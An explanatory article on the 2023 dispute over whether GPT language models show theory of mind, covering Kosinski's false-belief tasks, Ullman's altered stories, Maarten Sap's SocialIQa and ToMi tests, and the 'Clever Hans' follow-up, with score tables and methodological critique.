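# Maarten Sap and the 2023 dispute over theory of mind in language models

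## What Kosinski claimed in February 2023

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and feelings to others and to use them to predict behaviour. In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, reported that the newest GPT models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, could solve the stories psychologists use to test children for this ability. He suggested that it may have emerged by itself as the models got better at language. Other researchers objected within two weeks, and the dispute has continued through several rounds of new tests.

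Kosinski's best-known earlier work found that facial recognition software could predict people's political leanings and sexual orientation (Gilson, 2023, *Are A.I. Text Generators Thinking Like Humans*). Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, came to theory of mind from research on social common sense. In 2019 he and his colleagues built SocialIQa, a multiple-choice test about people's motives, feelings and next actions, and in 2022 he led a paper that found GPT-3 weak at theory of mind.

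The dispute is about large language models, which are neural networks that have learned from vast amounts of text to predict the next word in a passage. They do this by assigning a probability to each word that might follow. The company OpenAI makes the GPT series of these models.

### Why psychologists ask about false beliefs

In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff reported that chimpanzees could pick out the solution to a problem that someone else faced, and concluded that chimpanzees recognise the goals of others. In *Factive Theory of Mind*, Phillips and Norby trace the false-belief task to the replies to this report. Several philosophers pointed out that a chimpanzee could succeed by knowing which solutions go with which problems, without considering anyone's mind. They proposed asking about a belief that the subject knows is false, because a subject who relied only on their own view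 of the world would then answer wrongly.

The best-known test of this kind is the Sally-Anne test, which Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) acted out with dolls in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see Anne move it. Children under four tend to answer "the box", where they know the marble is. Psychologists call this an unexpected transfer task.

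In an unexpected contents task, a container's label does not match what is inside. In one of Kosinski's stories, a character called Sam finds a bag she has never seen before. It is labelled "chocolate" but holds popcorn. Sam cannot see inside and reads the label, so she believes the bag contains chocolate. To work this out, the reader has to remember that the bag holds popcorn without assuming that Sam knows it.

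Children typically pass both kinds of task at about four to four and a half, according to *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind*. Passing is good evidence of a fairly narrow ability. Phillips and Norby argue that most everyday mind-reading has nothing to do with false beliefs, because people mostly keep track of what others know or whether they saw something too. A set of false-belief stories tests almost none of that.

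### The forty stories

Gilson writes that Kosinski had tested earlier GPT models on 20 contents stories and shelved the project when the models did badly. In January 2023 he tried again with the latest releases, and "suddenly" the answers were right. He posted a preprint on 4 February and a revised version, titled *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, six days later.

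It used 40 tasks, 20 of each kind. Research assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote them from scratch, since the models might have met the classic versions in their training text. The models got no worked examples and no special training for the task. After each story Kosinski gave the model an unfinished sentence and looked at which word it put next, then reset it before trying another. For the popcorn story there were three such prompts:

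- A contents prompt, in which Sam opens the bag and sees that it is full of something. GPT-3.5, the newest model in the February preprint, gave "popcorn" a probability of 100%.
- A belief prompt, about what Sam believes the bag is full of. "Chocolate" got 99%.
- An indirect prompt, in which Sam is delighted to have found the bag because she loves eating something. "Chocolate" got 82% and "popcorn" 14%.

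Kosinski added the indirect prompt because the word "believes" might itself be a hint. Why mention a belief at all, unless it is wrong?

Kosinski's main transfer story replaced the marble with a cat. John puts the cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves it to a box, and John returns. GPT-3.5 assigned a probability of 100% to the cat being in the box, and 98% each to John thinking it was in the basket and looking for it there.

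Each task also had a reversed version that swapped popcorn and chocolate, or basket and box. A model had to get all six answers right to solve a task, so it was unlikely to succeed by guessing. The scores changed somewhat between the February preprint and Kosinski's revision of 14 March 2023, which added GPT-4. The ages are those of the children whose performance he judged comparable to the models'.

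| Model | Version of 10 February | Version of 14 March |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, first version (May 2020) | about 30%, below five-year-olds | about 40%, three-and-a-half-year-olds |
| GPT-3, second version (January 2022) | 70%, seven-year-olds | 70%, six-year-olds |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2022) | 93%, nine-year-olds | about 90%, seven-year-olds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | not included | 95% |

GPT-1, GPT-2 and the smaller models in the GPT-3 family solved next to nothing in February.

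The ages deserve less weight than they got. GPT-3.5 dropped from nine years old to seven between February and March, with hardly any change in its score, because Kosinski changed his source for the children's results. In March he replaced the paper he had used in February with Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), whose *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* pooled 178 studies. He argued that his format was in some ways harder than the children's, because it had no puppets or pictures to help and used open-ended questions instead of yes-or-no ones. That may be so, but it is another reason to doubt that the two sets of scores are comparable.

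The rise from one model to the next is more interesting, and Kosinski checked what lay behind it. He shuffled the words of the popcorn story and the cat story into 10,000 random orders each. GPT-3.5 then produced the right pattern of answers 3% of the time for the popcorn story and 11% for the cat story, while tossing a coin for each answer would give 12.5%. So it was not just counting how often "popcorn" and "chocolate" appeared. He also fed it the two stories one sentence at a time. In an extended cat story, the probability GPT-3.5 gave to John looking in the basket fell to 10% when Mark first moved the cat while John was watching. It stayed high when Mark moved the cat without John seeing.

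That last result is probably the best evidence in the preprint, and it comes from a single story. The character holds a false belief in all 40 scored tasks, so a model that had only learned to complete "she believes" with whatever is on the label would answer every belief prompt in the contents tasks correctly, including those in the reversed versions. The design lacked true-belief controls, minimally changed stories in which the character knows the truth. Kosinski added them in his revised study, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), in which GPT-3.5 solved only 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75%.

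### By-product or hidden pattern

Nobody had built theory of mind into these models, and Kosinski saw no sign that anybody knew how to. He thought they had acquired it as a by-product of learning to predict text. Human writing is full of people who believe, want and suspect different things. To understand a sentence like "Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy", a reader has to grasp that Floriane may not think so and that Akasha may be miserable. A model trained to predict such text would do better if it could track mental states, so training might produce that ability.

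Kosinski gave two reasons to think theory of mind could have emerged in GPT-3.5. First, image-recognition networks had learned to count without being designed to, and language models had picked up translation and arithmetic. Second, theory of mind in people is closely tied to language ability and develops late in those who grow up with very little exposure to language. These reasons make this less implausible but don't show that it happened, and Kosinski used them roughly that way. He wrote of a "ToM-like ability" and asked for caution. In the New York Times article *Can a Machine Know That We Know What It Knows?*, Whang gave the conclusion as "Machines have theory of mind."

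Kosinski allowed that the models might instead be solving the tasks "by discovering and leveraging some unknown language patterns", without theory of mind. He thought this would be just as remarkable, since neither he nor, presumably, the psychologists who devised the tasks had noticed any such patterns. Decades of research on children would also need another look, he argued, because if a machine can pass the tests without theory of mind, children might be doing the same.

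Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, AI researchers at New York University, suggested instead that GPT had been trained on articles about these tests and had memorised the answers. Kosinski replied that his stories were new. That addresses word-for-word recall, but the stories put new details into an old plot, and a model could have learned the plot.

### Ullman's altered stories

On 16 February 2023 Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, posted a reply, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. He changed small details in Kosinski's popcorn and cat stories so that the character should believe something different. He kept Kosinski's procedure and tested only GPT-3.5, reasoning that if the best model failed, weaker ones would too. The percentages in the table are the probabilities that GPT-3.5 gave to the answer that was right in the original story but wrong in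 the altered one ("chocolate", or the container where John left the cat). The last column covers the indirect prompts, about what Sam loves eating or where the man will look.

| Change to the story | Belief prompt | Indirect prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The popcorn bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
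| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around | 97% | 74% |
| Mark has phoned John to say he will move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

In the original stories these answers had scored between 82% and 99%, so GPT-3.5 hardly reacted to the changes on the belief prompts. The correct answer came out ahead only on the indirect prompt for the transparent bag, with 58% for "popcorn", and even that result was fragile. An early version of Ullman's paper had reported a failure there too. He later traced the discrepancy to a stray double space in his prompt, which had changed the model's answer back to "chocolate".

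Some of the eight stories are less fair than others. The altered cat stories keep Kosinski's line that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which nudges a reader towards the answer to the original story. In the story about Mark, the line becomes "They don't know", which is odd because Mark moved the cat himself. Ullman reports no human answers for comparison, and he chose which variations to show. Still, it is hard to explain away GPT-3.5's answer that a woman who fills a bag with popcorn and labels it "chocolate" believes the label.

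Ullman argues that eight failures on trivial changes should outweigh dozens of successes. He compares the case to a machine that is said to have learned to multiply. It gets a hundred problems like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 right, then fails completely on 213 × 261. Nobody would average these results and announce 99% success at multiplication. The failure suggests that the machine memorised the easy answers, because a machine that had learned the general method would also solve the hard problem. Ullman adds that people are quick to see minds where there are none, as they see faces in clouds, so the starting assumption should be that a model does not have theory of mind.

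The argument works well against the claim that GPT-3.5 had a general, reliable ability, but it is less useful for identifying what was missing. Unlike multiplication, which is one skill, a story about a see-through bag requires several, and Ullman himself grants that the error with the cat on the basket might reflect trouble with scenes or with words like "on". In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story a little at a time to find where models went wrong. The models often missed the commonsense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites later work in which spelling out such implications removed many of the errors on Ullman's stories.

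That may partly support Kosinski's claim. A model that answers correctly once it is told what Sam can see has some grasp of how seeing leads to believing. But working out what someone can see is a large part of working out what they think, and children do it without the hint.

Ullman expected later models to pass his variations, and they have proved more robust to such changes. He held that even then, people would not have to choose, as Kosinski had argued, between crediting the models with theory of mind and discarding the test. People judge minds by behaviour and by what they know of the process behind it. A recorded "have a nice day", for example, is not friendly, and ignoring it is not rude. A child has learned from far less language than a model and is probably built differently, so the same test can be informative about the child but not about the model. This position is coherent, but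 if no set of right answers would be enough, the question has to be settled by looking at how the models work, which Ullman's paper does not do.

He also declined to turn his variations into a systematic test set because he feared that models would be trained on it and improve without anyone learning what they had understood. In a footnote, he conceded that his paper had probably already contributed to this problem, and apologised.

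## Sap's own tests of GPT models and what he told the press

Sap had tested GPT-3 before Kosinski's preprint appeared, using stories with the true-belief controls that Kosinski's forty stories lacked. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, October 2022) reported that the model did badly. The tests used the original GPT-3, which had been trained only to predict text. Kosinski later found that the first version of GPT-3 also did poorly, solving about 40% of his tasks, so the 2022 results don't directly contradict his claim, which rested on later models.

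### What GPT-3 got wrong

The first of Sap and colleagues' two tests was SocialIQa, which describes an everyday situation in a sentence or two, asks a question about it and offers three answers. They ran 1,954 of these questions, showing GPT-3 up to 35 solved examples beforehand, and took the answer it gave the highest probability as its choice. At best, GPT-3 got 55% right. Guessing would get 33%, and people score more than 30 points higher than GPT-3 did.

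GPT-3 did 5 to 15 points better on questions about the main character than on questions about anyone else. In one item, Aubrey makes extra money over the summer by babysitting Tracy's children, and the question is what Tracy will want to do next. The right answer is to let Aubrey know she is appreciated. GPT-3 chose saving up for a vacation, which is what Aubrey might do.

Many SocialIQa questions need little more than a sense of how people usually behave. The second test, ToMi, is much closer to Kosinski's tasks. A program generates its stories by choosing characters, an object and some containers, and it inserts irrelevant sentences, such as one about a character who hates radishes. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, give an example in which Jackson and Chloe enter a hall and a pair of boots is in the bathtub. Jackson leaves for the dining room,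 and Chloe moves the boots to the pantry. The questions are:

| Type | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Where were the boots at the beginning? | Bathtub |
| Reality | Where are the boots really? | Pantry |
| First-order belief | Where will Chloe look for the boots? | Pantry |
| Second-order belief | Where does Chloe think Jackson will look for the boots? | Bathtub |

The first-order question is a true-belief control, because Chloe moved the boots herself. The same question about Jackson would test a false belief, and the answer would be the bathtub.

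Sap and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 519 questions about facts (memory and reality) and 1,342 about beliefs. Given a few solved examples, it answered 90–100% of the fact questions correctly but only 55–60% of the belief questions. It was much better at tracking where an object was than at tracking who knew its location. Both kinds of question come with the same kind of story, so the stories' stilted prose and odd details can't be the main reason for its errors on belief questions.

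When GPT-3 erred, it tended to choose the location that the story mentioned last. In one story, James leaves the playroom and Jackson then moves some beans from a treasure chest to the pantry. GPT-3 answered that James would look in the pantry. Researchers had already noticed that language models favour recent text, which they call recency bias. GPT-3 learned to overcome this bias on fact questions, because their wording shows which location is right. "Really" indicates the last location, and "at the beginning" indicates the first. No such rule works for belief questions, since the answer depends on who was in the room. The bias was strongest when GPT-3 was given about four solved examples, at which point its accuracy peaked on true beliefs and fell on false ones.

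It also makes the 60% score look better than it is. The last location is the right answer to all 778 true-belief questions, so a program that always named it would score 58% on the belief questions without keeping track of any character.

Some of ToMi's official answers are wrong. Sap's team removed more than 800 of the 5,994 test stories because the official answers to some false-belief questions assumed that the absent character knew everything. Those errors remain in the unfiltered version. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a program to work out the answers to ToMi's second-order questions. Its answers differed from the official ones on about a third of the 1,448 questions that ToMi classes as not needing theory of mind, so a model that answers those questions correctly loses marks.

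### Why text might not be enough

Sap and colleagues drew on pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context, to explain GPT-3's difficulty with social reasoning. GPT-3 had learned from what they call static text, such as news articles, books and encyclopedia entries, written for a general audience. They suggested that this kind of text is poorly suited to teaching social reasoning.

Writers leave out what their readers already know. Hardly anyone writes that a man who has left the room can't see what happens in it, so a model has few chances to learn this. Most texts also follow one protagonist and describe the other characters' thoughts less, which would explain the trouble with Tracy. A text also doesn't show what its author decided not to write. If someone says that Taylor lives "somewhere in the U.S.", a listener can infer that the speaker doesn't know the address or doesn't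 want to share it, but only by thinking of the more precise answers the speaker could have given. Finally, people learn language in conversation, where they find out at once whether the other person has understood, while a model that learns from finished text gets no such feedback.

All this is speculation that the experiments don't test. Sap and colleagues mention another possible reason for the poor results on SocialIQa: its questions contain pronouns, and GPT-3 may have lost track of who "they" were. This can't explain the results on ToMi, which has no pronouns. Kosinski, by contrast, thought the same kind of training text could teach a model to track mental states. Both views may be partly right, since a skill can be useful to a model even if little of its training text teaches it.

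Sap's doubt that bigger models would be enough comes partly from this account and partly from the scores, since the largest GPT-3 did only a little better than the smaller ones on both tests. A result in an appendix to the paper fits this doubt less well. Google's PaLM, a larger model, scored 73% on SocialIQa with at most five solved examples, 18 points above GPT-3's best score with 35 examples.

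Sap and colleagues proposed training models on dialogue and on "socially grounded" text that spells out what people think and intend, such as the Social Stories that help autistic people with social situations, instead of relying on size. They also suggested designing models with a built-in focus on people, and letting models learn from interaction with humans or simulated partners. But they noted that socially grounded text is scarce and expensive to write, and that models that learn in simulations often do badly outside them. They thought it might work best for a model to learn first from static text and then from human feedback.

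The makers of ChatGPT did something like this last step, and it seems to have mattered. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) tested whether models could tell what one character thinks another believes. The stories mentioned two colours in random order, so that models couldn't pass by always naming the last one. Models trained only to predict text failed at every size, up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Models with additional training to follow instructions passed from about 7 billion parameters upwards, and the most advanced ones made no errors. Size therefore helped, but only in models whose training went beyond static text. Success near the threshold was fragile, and one model with 8 billion parameters got 88% on the first set of stories but went back to guessing by position when the story was about a moved object.

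### The appendix on GPT-4

On 30 March 2023 Sap and colleagues added an appendix on the newer models. By then they had to answer both Kosinski's claim and one from Microsoft researchers, who wrote in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that GPT-4 "has a very advanced level of theory of mind". According to Shapira and colleagues, including Sap, that statement was based on ten examples.

For the appendix, Sap and colleagues drew 400 questions at random from each test and gave the models no solved examples. OpenAI no longer revealed the probabilities its newest models assigned to each answer, so these models had to pick a lettered option. The table gives Sap and colleagues' results, except the ToMi totals, which come from Shapira and colleagues, who also used 400 questions. GPT-3.5 here means the chat version of March 2023.

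| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQa | 67% | 79% |
| ToMi, all questions | 70% | 70% |
| ToMi, belief questions only | 60% | 59% |

On SocialIQa, GPT-4 scored within 10 points of people, though it still did 7 points worse on questions about secondary characters. Sap and colleagues warned against reading much into this, because the answers may have been in its training text. OpenAI had acknowledged that some data from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, had got into that text, and BIG-Bench includes the SocialIQa questions Sap's team used.

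That worry doesn't apply in the same way to ToMi, because leaked answers would have raised the score, and GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-3 on belief questions. The newer models had improved only on questions about facts. Requiring an answer of only a letter doesn't explain much either, because the total scores rose from 70% to 73% when Shapira and colleagues let the models reason step by step first.

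Sap and colleagues wrote that these results debunked the claim that theory of mind had emerged. Kosinski's tasks were all first-order, while more than half of ToMi's belief questions are second-order, but this difference isn't enough to defend the claim. If GPT-4 had answered 95% of the first-order questions correctly, as it did Kosinski's tasks, it would have had to get fewer than 30% of the second-order ones right, far below chance, to score 59% on the usual mix of questions. More likely it had trouble with both. The two tests also differ in style and in many other ways, but a general ability should have carried over from one to the other better than this.

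Later models have done better on ToMi. In *PICTURE*, Jeon and Lee (2026) found that with a plain prompt, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, correctly answered 80% of ToMi's false-belief questions and 75% of all its questions. Both figures rose above 90% when they told the model to first work out what the character knows and doesn't know.

### Seventy per cent or sixty

Two press reports gave different figures for Sap's results. On 27 March 2023, Whang reported in The New York Times that Sap had given language models more than 1,000 theory of mind tests, and that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had passed only about 70%. In brackets, the article described this as their success rate at attributing false beliefs. Discover Magazine's *Have AI Language Models Achieved Theory of Mind?*, published on 4 May 2023, reported that GPT-4 scored just 60% on more than 1,300 questions about what characters were thinking.

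In the ToMi results, the 70% matches the score over all questions, including those about where the boots really are, and the 60% matches the score on the belief questions alone. With the mix of questions in the 2022 test, a model that gets 96% of the fact questions and 60% of the belief questions right will score 70% overall. The explanation in the Times therefore made the models look better than they were. On false-belief questions alone, Shapira and colleagues put GPT-3.5 at 46%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. The "more than 1,300" in Discover probably refers to the 1,342 belief questions that GPT-3 answered in 2022, since the appendix reports only 400 ToMi questions for GPT-4.

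Sap told Discover Magazine that the models are "really easily tricked into using all the context", without sorting out which parts are relevant. This fits GPT-3.5's errors on Ullman's altered stories, where it relied on the bag's label even when Sam couldn't read. It fits the ToMi results less well, because models handled the same distractions when the question was about a fact. Sap repeated his doubts about scale and said that with text scraped from the web "everything is just neural soup". He would rather train models on carefully written text with plenty of dialogue.

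GPT-4 scored 95% on Kosinski's tasks. Sap told the Times that even passing 95% of the time would not be evidence of real theory of mind, because machines tend to fail in a patterned way and often rely on "spurious correlations". These are surface patterns in a test that lead to the right answer without the reasoning the test is meant to measure.

### What would count as evidence

The 2022 paper has a more careful version of the argument that a score of 95% would not be evidence of theory of mind. Sap and colleagues wrote that the abilities SocialIQa and ToMi test are "necessary but not sufficient" for theory of mind. A model that has theory of mind should solve both tests, but a model without it might solve them too, for instance by working out how the program behind ToMi constructs its stories. On this view, a low score is more informative than a high one. Sap and colleagues added that shortcuts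 in their tests would only strengthen their conclusion, because GPT-3 had failed even with the shortcuts available.

"Not sufficient" is a weaker claim than "not evidence", and easier to defend. A high score is some evidence of theory of mind if a model without it would have been unlikely to score as well, which depends on the shortcuts the test allows. Kosinski's February stories allowed a large one because the character was always wrong. ToMi removes that shortcut but leaves others. A study by You and colleagues found that the two layers of belief rest on different events in only 36% of ToMi's second-order questions. In one of the remaining stories, Aiden moves a coat to a crate while Mila is in the room, and the question is where Aiden thinks Mila will look for it. Both of them saw the move, so a model can give the coat's actual location without considering what either of them believes.

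Shapira and colleagues write that a model which fails even one theory of mind task does not have theory of mind in general. Taken literally, that standard would disqualify people too. You et al. wrote stories with up to five layers of belief, and participants in a small pilot answered only a third of the main questions correctly when they weren't allowed to reread the stories. Failing a task counts against a model only if people can reliably do that task, as they presumably can with the simple stories in ToMi.

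The papers Sap co-wrote in 2023 explain, at least in part, what would count in a model's favour. Shapira and colleagues want a model to succeed on many different tasks, however the questions are worded. They warn that scores can differ greatly between types of question, so an average can hide a result like GPT-3.5's 46% on false beliefs. One remedy they suggest is to pair a hard question with an easy one and require the model to get both right. They are also wary of prompts that give away the structure of the task, so they would be less impressed by GPT-4o's 90% with Jeon and Lee's instructions than by the same score without them. Showing that the ability emerged by itself would also require knowing what was in the training data.

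*FANTOM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) adds two requirements from psychology. The character's belief has to differ from what the model has been told, since otherwise the model could answer from its own information. And the model shouldn't be able to reach the right answer by a simpler process, such as matching words in the question to words in the story. Kim and colleagues therefore ask about the same piece of information in several ways and check whether the answers agree. They also use conversations instead of narratives, because a narrator is likely to mention that Carlos didn't see the apple move, which reveals the answer.

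A model could meet these conditions, so evidence could count against Sap's position. None of the three papers sets a pass mark, though, so it is unclear how much evidence would be enough. The conditions also concern how robust the ability is, while Sap's comment in the Times was about whether it is real. Shapira and colleagues leave it to philosophers whether a machine could have a human-like theory of mind at all. For evidence beyond test scores, the 2022 paper suggests looking inside the models for representations of people and their mental states.

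## "Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?" and Kosinski's reply

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but relied on subtle hints from his owner. In May 2023 Natalie Shapira of Bar-Ilan University and seven co-authors, including Sap, borrowed his name for a paper on whether GPT models pass theory of mind tests in a similar way. They pointed out that Sap's 2022 paper and Kosinski's preprint had each used two tests and reached opposite conclusions. They gave 15 models six tests and published the results in March 2024 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference.

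### From triangles to faux pas

Two of the six tests were SocialIQa and ToMi. The table shows the other four. It gives scores for single questions and, for two of the tests, scores that count a story only if the model answered all its questions correctly. The first column of figures shows the score a program would get by always giving the test's most common answer.

| Test | Most common answer | Best of the 15 models | GPT-4 |
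|---|---|---|---|
| TriangleCOPA | 52% | 96% | 94% |
| Epistemic reasoning | 63% | 63% | 43% |
| Kosinski's tasks, original and altered: questions | 32% | 79% | 75% |
| Kosinski's tasks, original and altered: whole stories | 25% | 61% | 57% |
| Faux pas: questions | 55% | 74% | 74% |
| Faux pas: whole stories | 30% | 27% | 27% |

TriangleCOPA is about shapes that behave like people, based on a 1944 psychology film. In one item, a circle knocks on a door and a triangle hesitates to open it. The model must choose whether the triangle is unsure about letting the circle in or excited to see it. The word "hesitates" mostly gives the answer away, so a score of 96% is weak evidence that a model tracks beliefs.

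The epistemic reasoning test is closer to logic. If John knows that Ann thinks there is milk in the kitchen, it follows that Ann thinks so, but not that John does. GPT-4 scored below chance on these yes-or-no questions.

A faux pas is a remark that upsets or embarrasses someone because of something the speaker doesn't realise. In one of the 44 stories, Jeff is sitting in the lobby after a job interview when his two interviewers walk in, one telling the other that Jeff could have asked for much more money. The model has to say whether anyone said something they shouldn't have, what it was, who had the interview, and whether the speaker knew Jeff was there. Half the stories contain no faux pas.

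GPT-4 did better than any other model, but it answered all four questions correctly in only 27% of the stories, below the 30% baseline set by the fixed-answer program. That comparison is a bit unfair to GPT-4, because the program's mistakes were concentrated in the same stories. If mistakes were spread at random, GPT-4, which answered 74% of the single questions correctly, would get all four right in 30% of the stories, while the program, which answered 55% correctly, would do so in only 9%.

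Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, found the same weakness. GPT-4 did better than people at understanding irony and hints, and faux pas was the only test it failed. They attributed this failure to caution, because GPT-4 would not say definitely that the speaker didn't know, but when they asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know, it chose the latter. Meta's LLaMA2-70B, otherwise the weakest model they tested, did better than people on faux pas. *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT* suggests that this may only reflect a bias towards assuming that speakers don't know things.

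Caution is a less convincing explanation for the 27%. In their sample prompt for this test, Shapira and colleagues require a plain yes or no and tell the model to give the most probable answer if in doubt.

### Altering all forty tasks

Ullman had altered two of Kosinski's stories. Shapira and colleagues made the same kinds of changes to the whole set, producing up to four altered versions of each story. They also added true-belief controls to the contents tasks by correcting the label to match what was in the container.

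GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the belief questions correctly on the original transfer stories. It got 83.3% right when someone had told the character about the move, and 68.8% when the question was about the person who moved the object. It got 0% when the containers were transparent or when the object was on a container instead of in it. The January 2022 version of GPT-3 scored 66.7% and 71.4% on those two alterations.

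GPT-4's score of zero suggests that it was probably giving the original story's answer every time, since a confused model would sometimes pick the right container by luck. It seems to have learned the standard plot so well that it overlooked the changes, and GPT-3 may have done better only because it knew the plot less well. But the samples are small, with about 13 transfer stories for each kind of alteration.

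ChatGPT made the same mistake in a story with no transparent containers. Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B while both of them are in the room. ChatGPT answered that Natalie would look in box A because she "did not witness" the move.

The paper's text contradicts itself about transparent containers in the contents tasks. It lists them among the cases where newer models improved, and then among those where they got much worse. The scores fit the second statement. Pi and colleagues give them as 18.8% for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and got about 20% when they repeated the test. They then added different wordings to the stories, such as one in which a woman finds a transparent container of ice cream with "jam" on the label:

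| Wording | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent container, nothing added | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

Explaining what "transparent" means made no difference. GPT-3.5 barely beat chance even with the last wording, which comes close to giving the answer away. Pi and colleagues conclude that the models do more than match patterns, but that their theory of mind is less robust than people's. That seems about right for these two models.

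Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. Because writers leave out the obvious, a model may prefer surprising continuations to ones in which the character is right. Training to be helpful may also lead a model to assume that every detail matters, including an irrelevant label. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) adds that some of the stories encourage this. One says that "confusingly" a hard drive of audio files has a "video files" label, which primes the reader to expect a confused character. An engineer's boss then tells her to ignore the label.

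### What follows from a failure

The results support the paper's main conclusion that the models had some theory of mind abilities, but not robust ones. The paper also makes stronger claims, such as that failing even one task rules out general theory of mind. By that standard, stories with see-through bags might also disqualify people. Strachan and colleagues found that people also did worse on altered stories of this kind, though Hu and colleagues note that the models did worse still. Shapira and colleagues have no human scores for their altered stories, so it is hard to tell how much of GPT-4's failure is due to the stories themselves.

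"Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?" concedes that some failures may come from missing physical knowledge, and notes that a blind baby presumably wouldn't understand transparent containers either. But models also failed simpler stories. The researchers rewrote 30 ToMi stories as unfinished sentences, in Kosinski's format, and left out the second-order questions. GPT-4 scored 52% on these, against 87% on Kosinski's transfer stories. This is a good reply, because working out who was in the room doesn't require knowing about transparency.

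They also acknowledge that step-by-step reasoning might help GPT-4 where it did badly. They left it out of most of their tests because Kosinski had claimed that the models succeed without help, and because such prompts can work like the hints Hans got from his owner. Where they tried it, the results were mixed, and GPT-4's score on SocialIQa fell from 79% to 72%.

They also argue, like Ullman, that tests made for people do not carry over to models. A person who passes one theory of mind test will probably do well on others, but GPT-4 scored 94% on TriangleCOPA and 43% on epistemic reasoning. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) similarly report in *Position* that many open models were good at predicting what a partner would do but struggled to adapt to that partner, even when the partner's strategy was extremely simple. This supports the argument, but the same argument makes failing a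 human test weaker evidence that a model lacks theory of mind.

Shapira and colleagues also argue that claims of emergence are unfalsifiable without access to the training data. That is fair for GPT-4, whose data is secret, but researchers can test such claims on models they train themselves. Hu and colleagues suggest comparing models trained on text with and without words like "know" and "believe".

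Shapira and colleagues checked indirectly for leaked answers by testing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on SocialIQa's public questions and on a second set that its makers keep secret. Each model scored about the same on both sets. The team calls this result inconclusive, but it is weak evidence against memorisation, which should have raised the public score.

Kosinski replies that exposure to similar stories is "inevitable and central to our argument", because he thinks models learn theory of mind from such text. This makes his claim more plausible but less striking, since one might expect a model trained on many false-belief stories to get good at them.

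### Sixteen prompts per task

Kosinski revised his stories twice in 2023 in response to reviewers, and added the true-belief controls in the November version. In February 2024 he dropped the claim about emergence from the title, and later that year the journal PNAS published the study as *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*.

Each task now had a false-belief story and three controls. In the controls for the contents tasks, the character looks inside the container, the label is correct, or someone tells the character what is really inside. In those for the transfer tasks, the character watches the move, hears about it afterwards, or the object ends up back where it was. All four stories also had reversed versions, and each of the eight stories had two prompts, so a model had to get 16 answers right to solve one task.

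This is much stricter than it may sound. If errors were independent, a model that got 90% of the prompts right would solve about 19% of the tasks, and one that got 98% right would solve about 72%. GPT-3.5 solved 20% and GPT-4 solved 75%, so even GPT-3.5 may have answered most prompts correctly. But errors probably cluster in certain tasks, so both models' accuracy per prompt was probably lower than this calculation suggests.

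The November 2022 version of GPT-3.5, the one in the February preprint, solved 90% of the original tasks. Its score fell by a third, to 60%, when Kosinski rewrote the stories, and to 20% when he added the true-belief controls. GPT-4 dropped much less, from 95% to 75%, which Kosinski takes as a sign of robustness. It solved 90% of the contents tasks and 60% of the transfer tasks.

Kosinski kept his conclusion about emergence and compared GPT-4 to six-year-olds. The comparison is even looser than before, since the children did not have to answer 16 prompts correctly to pass each task.

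Differences between the tests could explain why GPT-4 solved 75% of these tasks but scored 0% on some of Shapira and colleagues' stories. None of Kosinski's controls has a transparent container or an object on top of a container, and in his revised cat story the characters close the box and the basket. He adopted only one of Ullman's changes, the informed character, which GPT-4 had also handled fairly well in Shapira and colleagues' test. The revised study shows that GPT-4 did not simply assume that the character is always wrong, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 could handle less familiar changes.

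Kosinski lists the "Clever Hans" paper, and even Sap's 2022 paper, among studies that found abilities resembling theory of mind in language models. That is half right for "Clever Hans", which found some ability but not a robust one, and hard to defend for Sap's 2022 paper. He does not directly answer the arguments in "Clever Hans", but he does answer similar ones from Ullman. He writes that a few white swans, meaning tasks a model can't solve, do not prove that there are no black ones. This works against the claim that models have no theory of mind at all. But an altered story can also reveal how the model solved the original, which the swan argument does not address.

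He also recalls an intelligence test item that underprivileged children failed because they didn't know what a regatta was. In the same way, GPT-3.5 may have failed Ullman's stories because it didn't understand transparency. Pi and colleagues' results make this less likely, since telling the model that anyone can see inside the container did not help.

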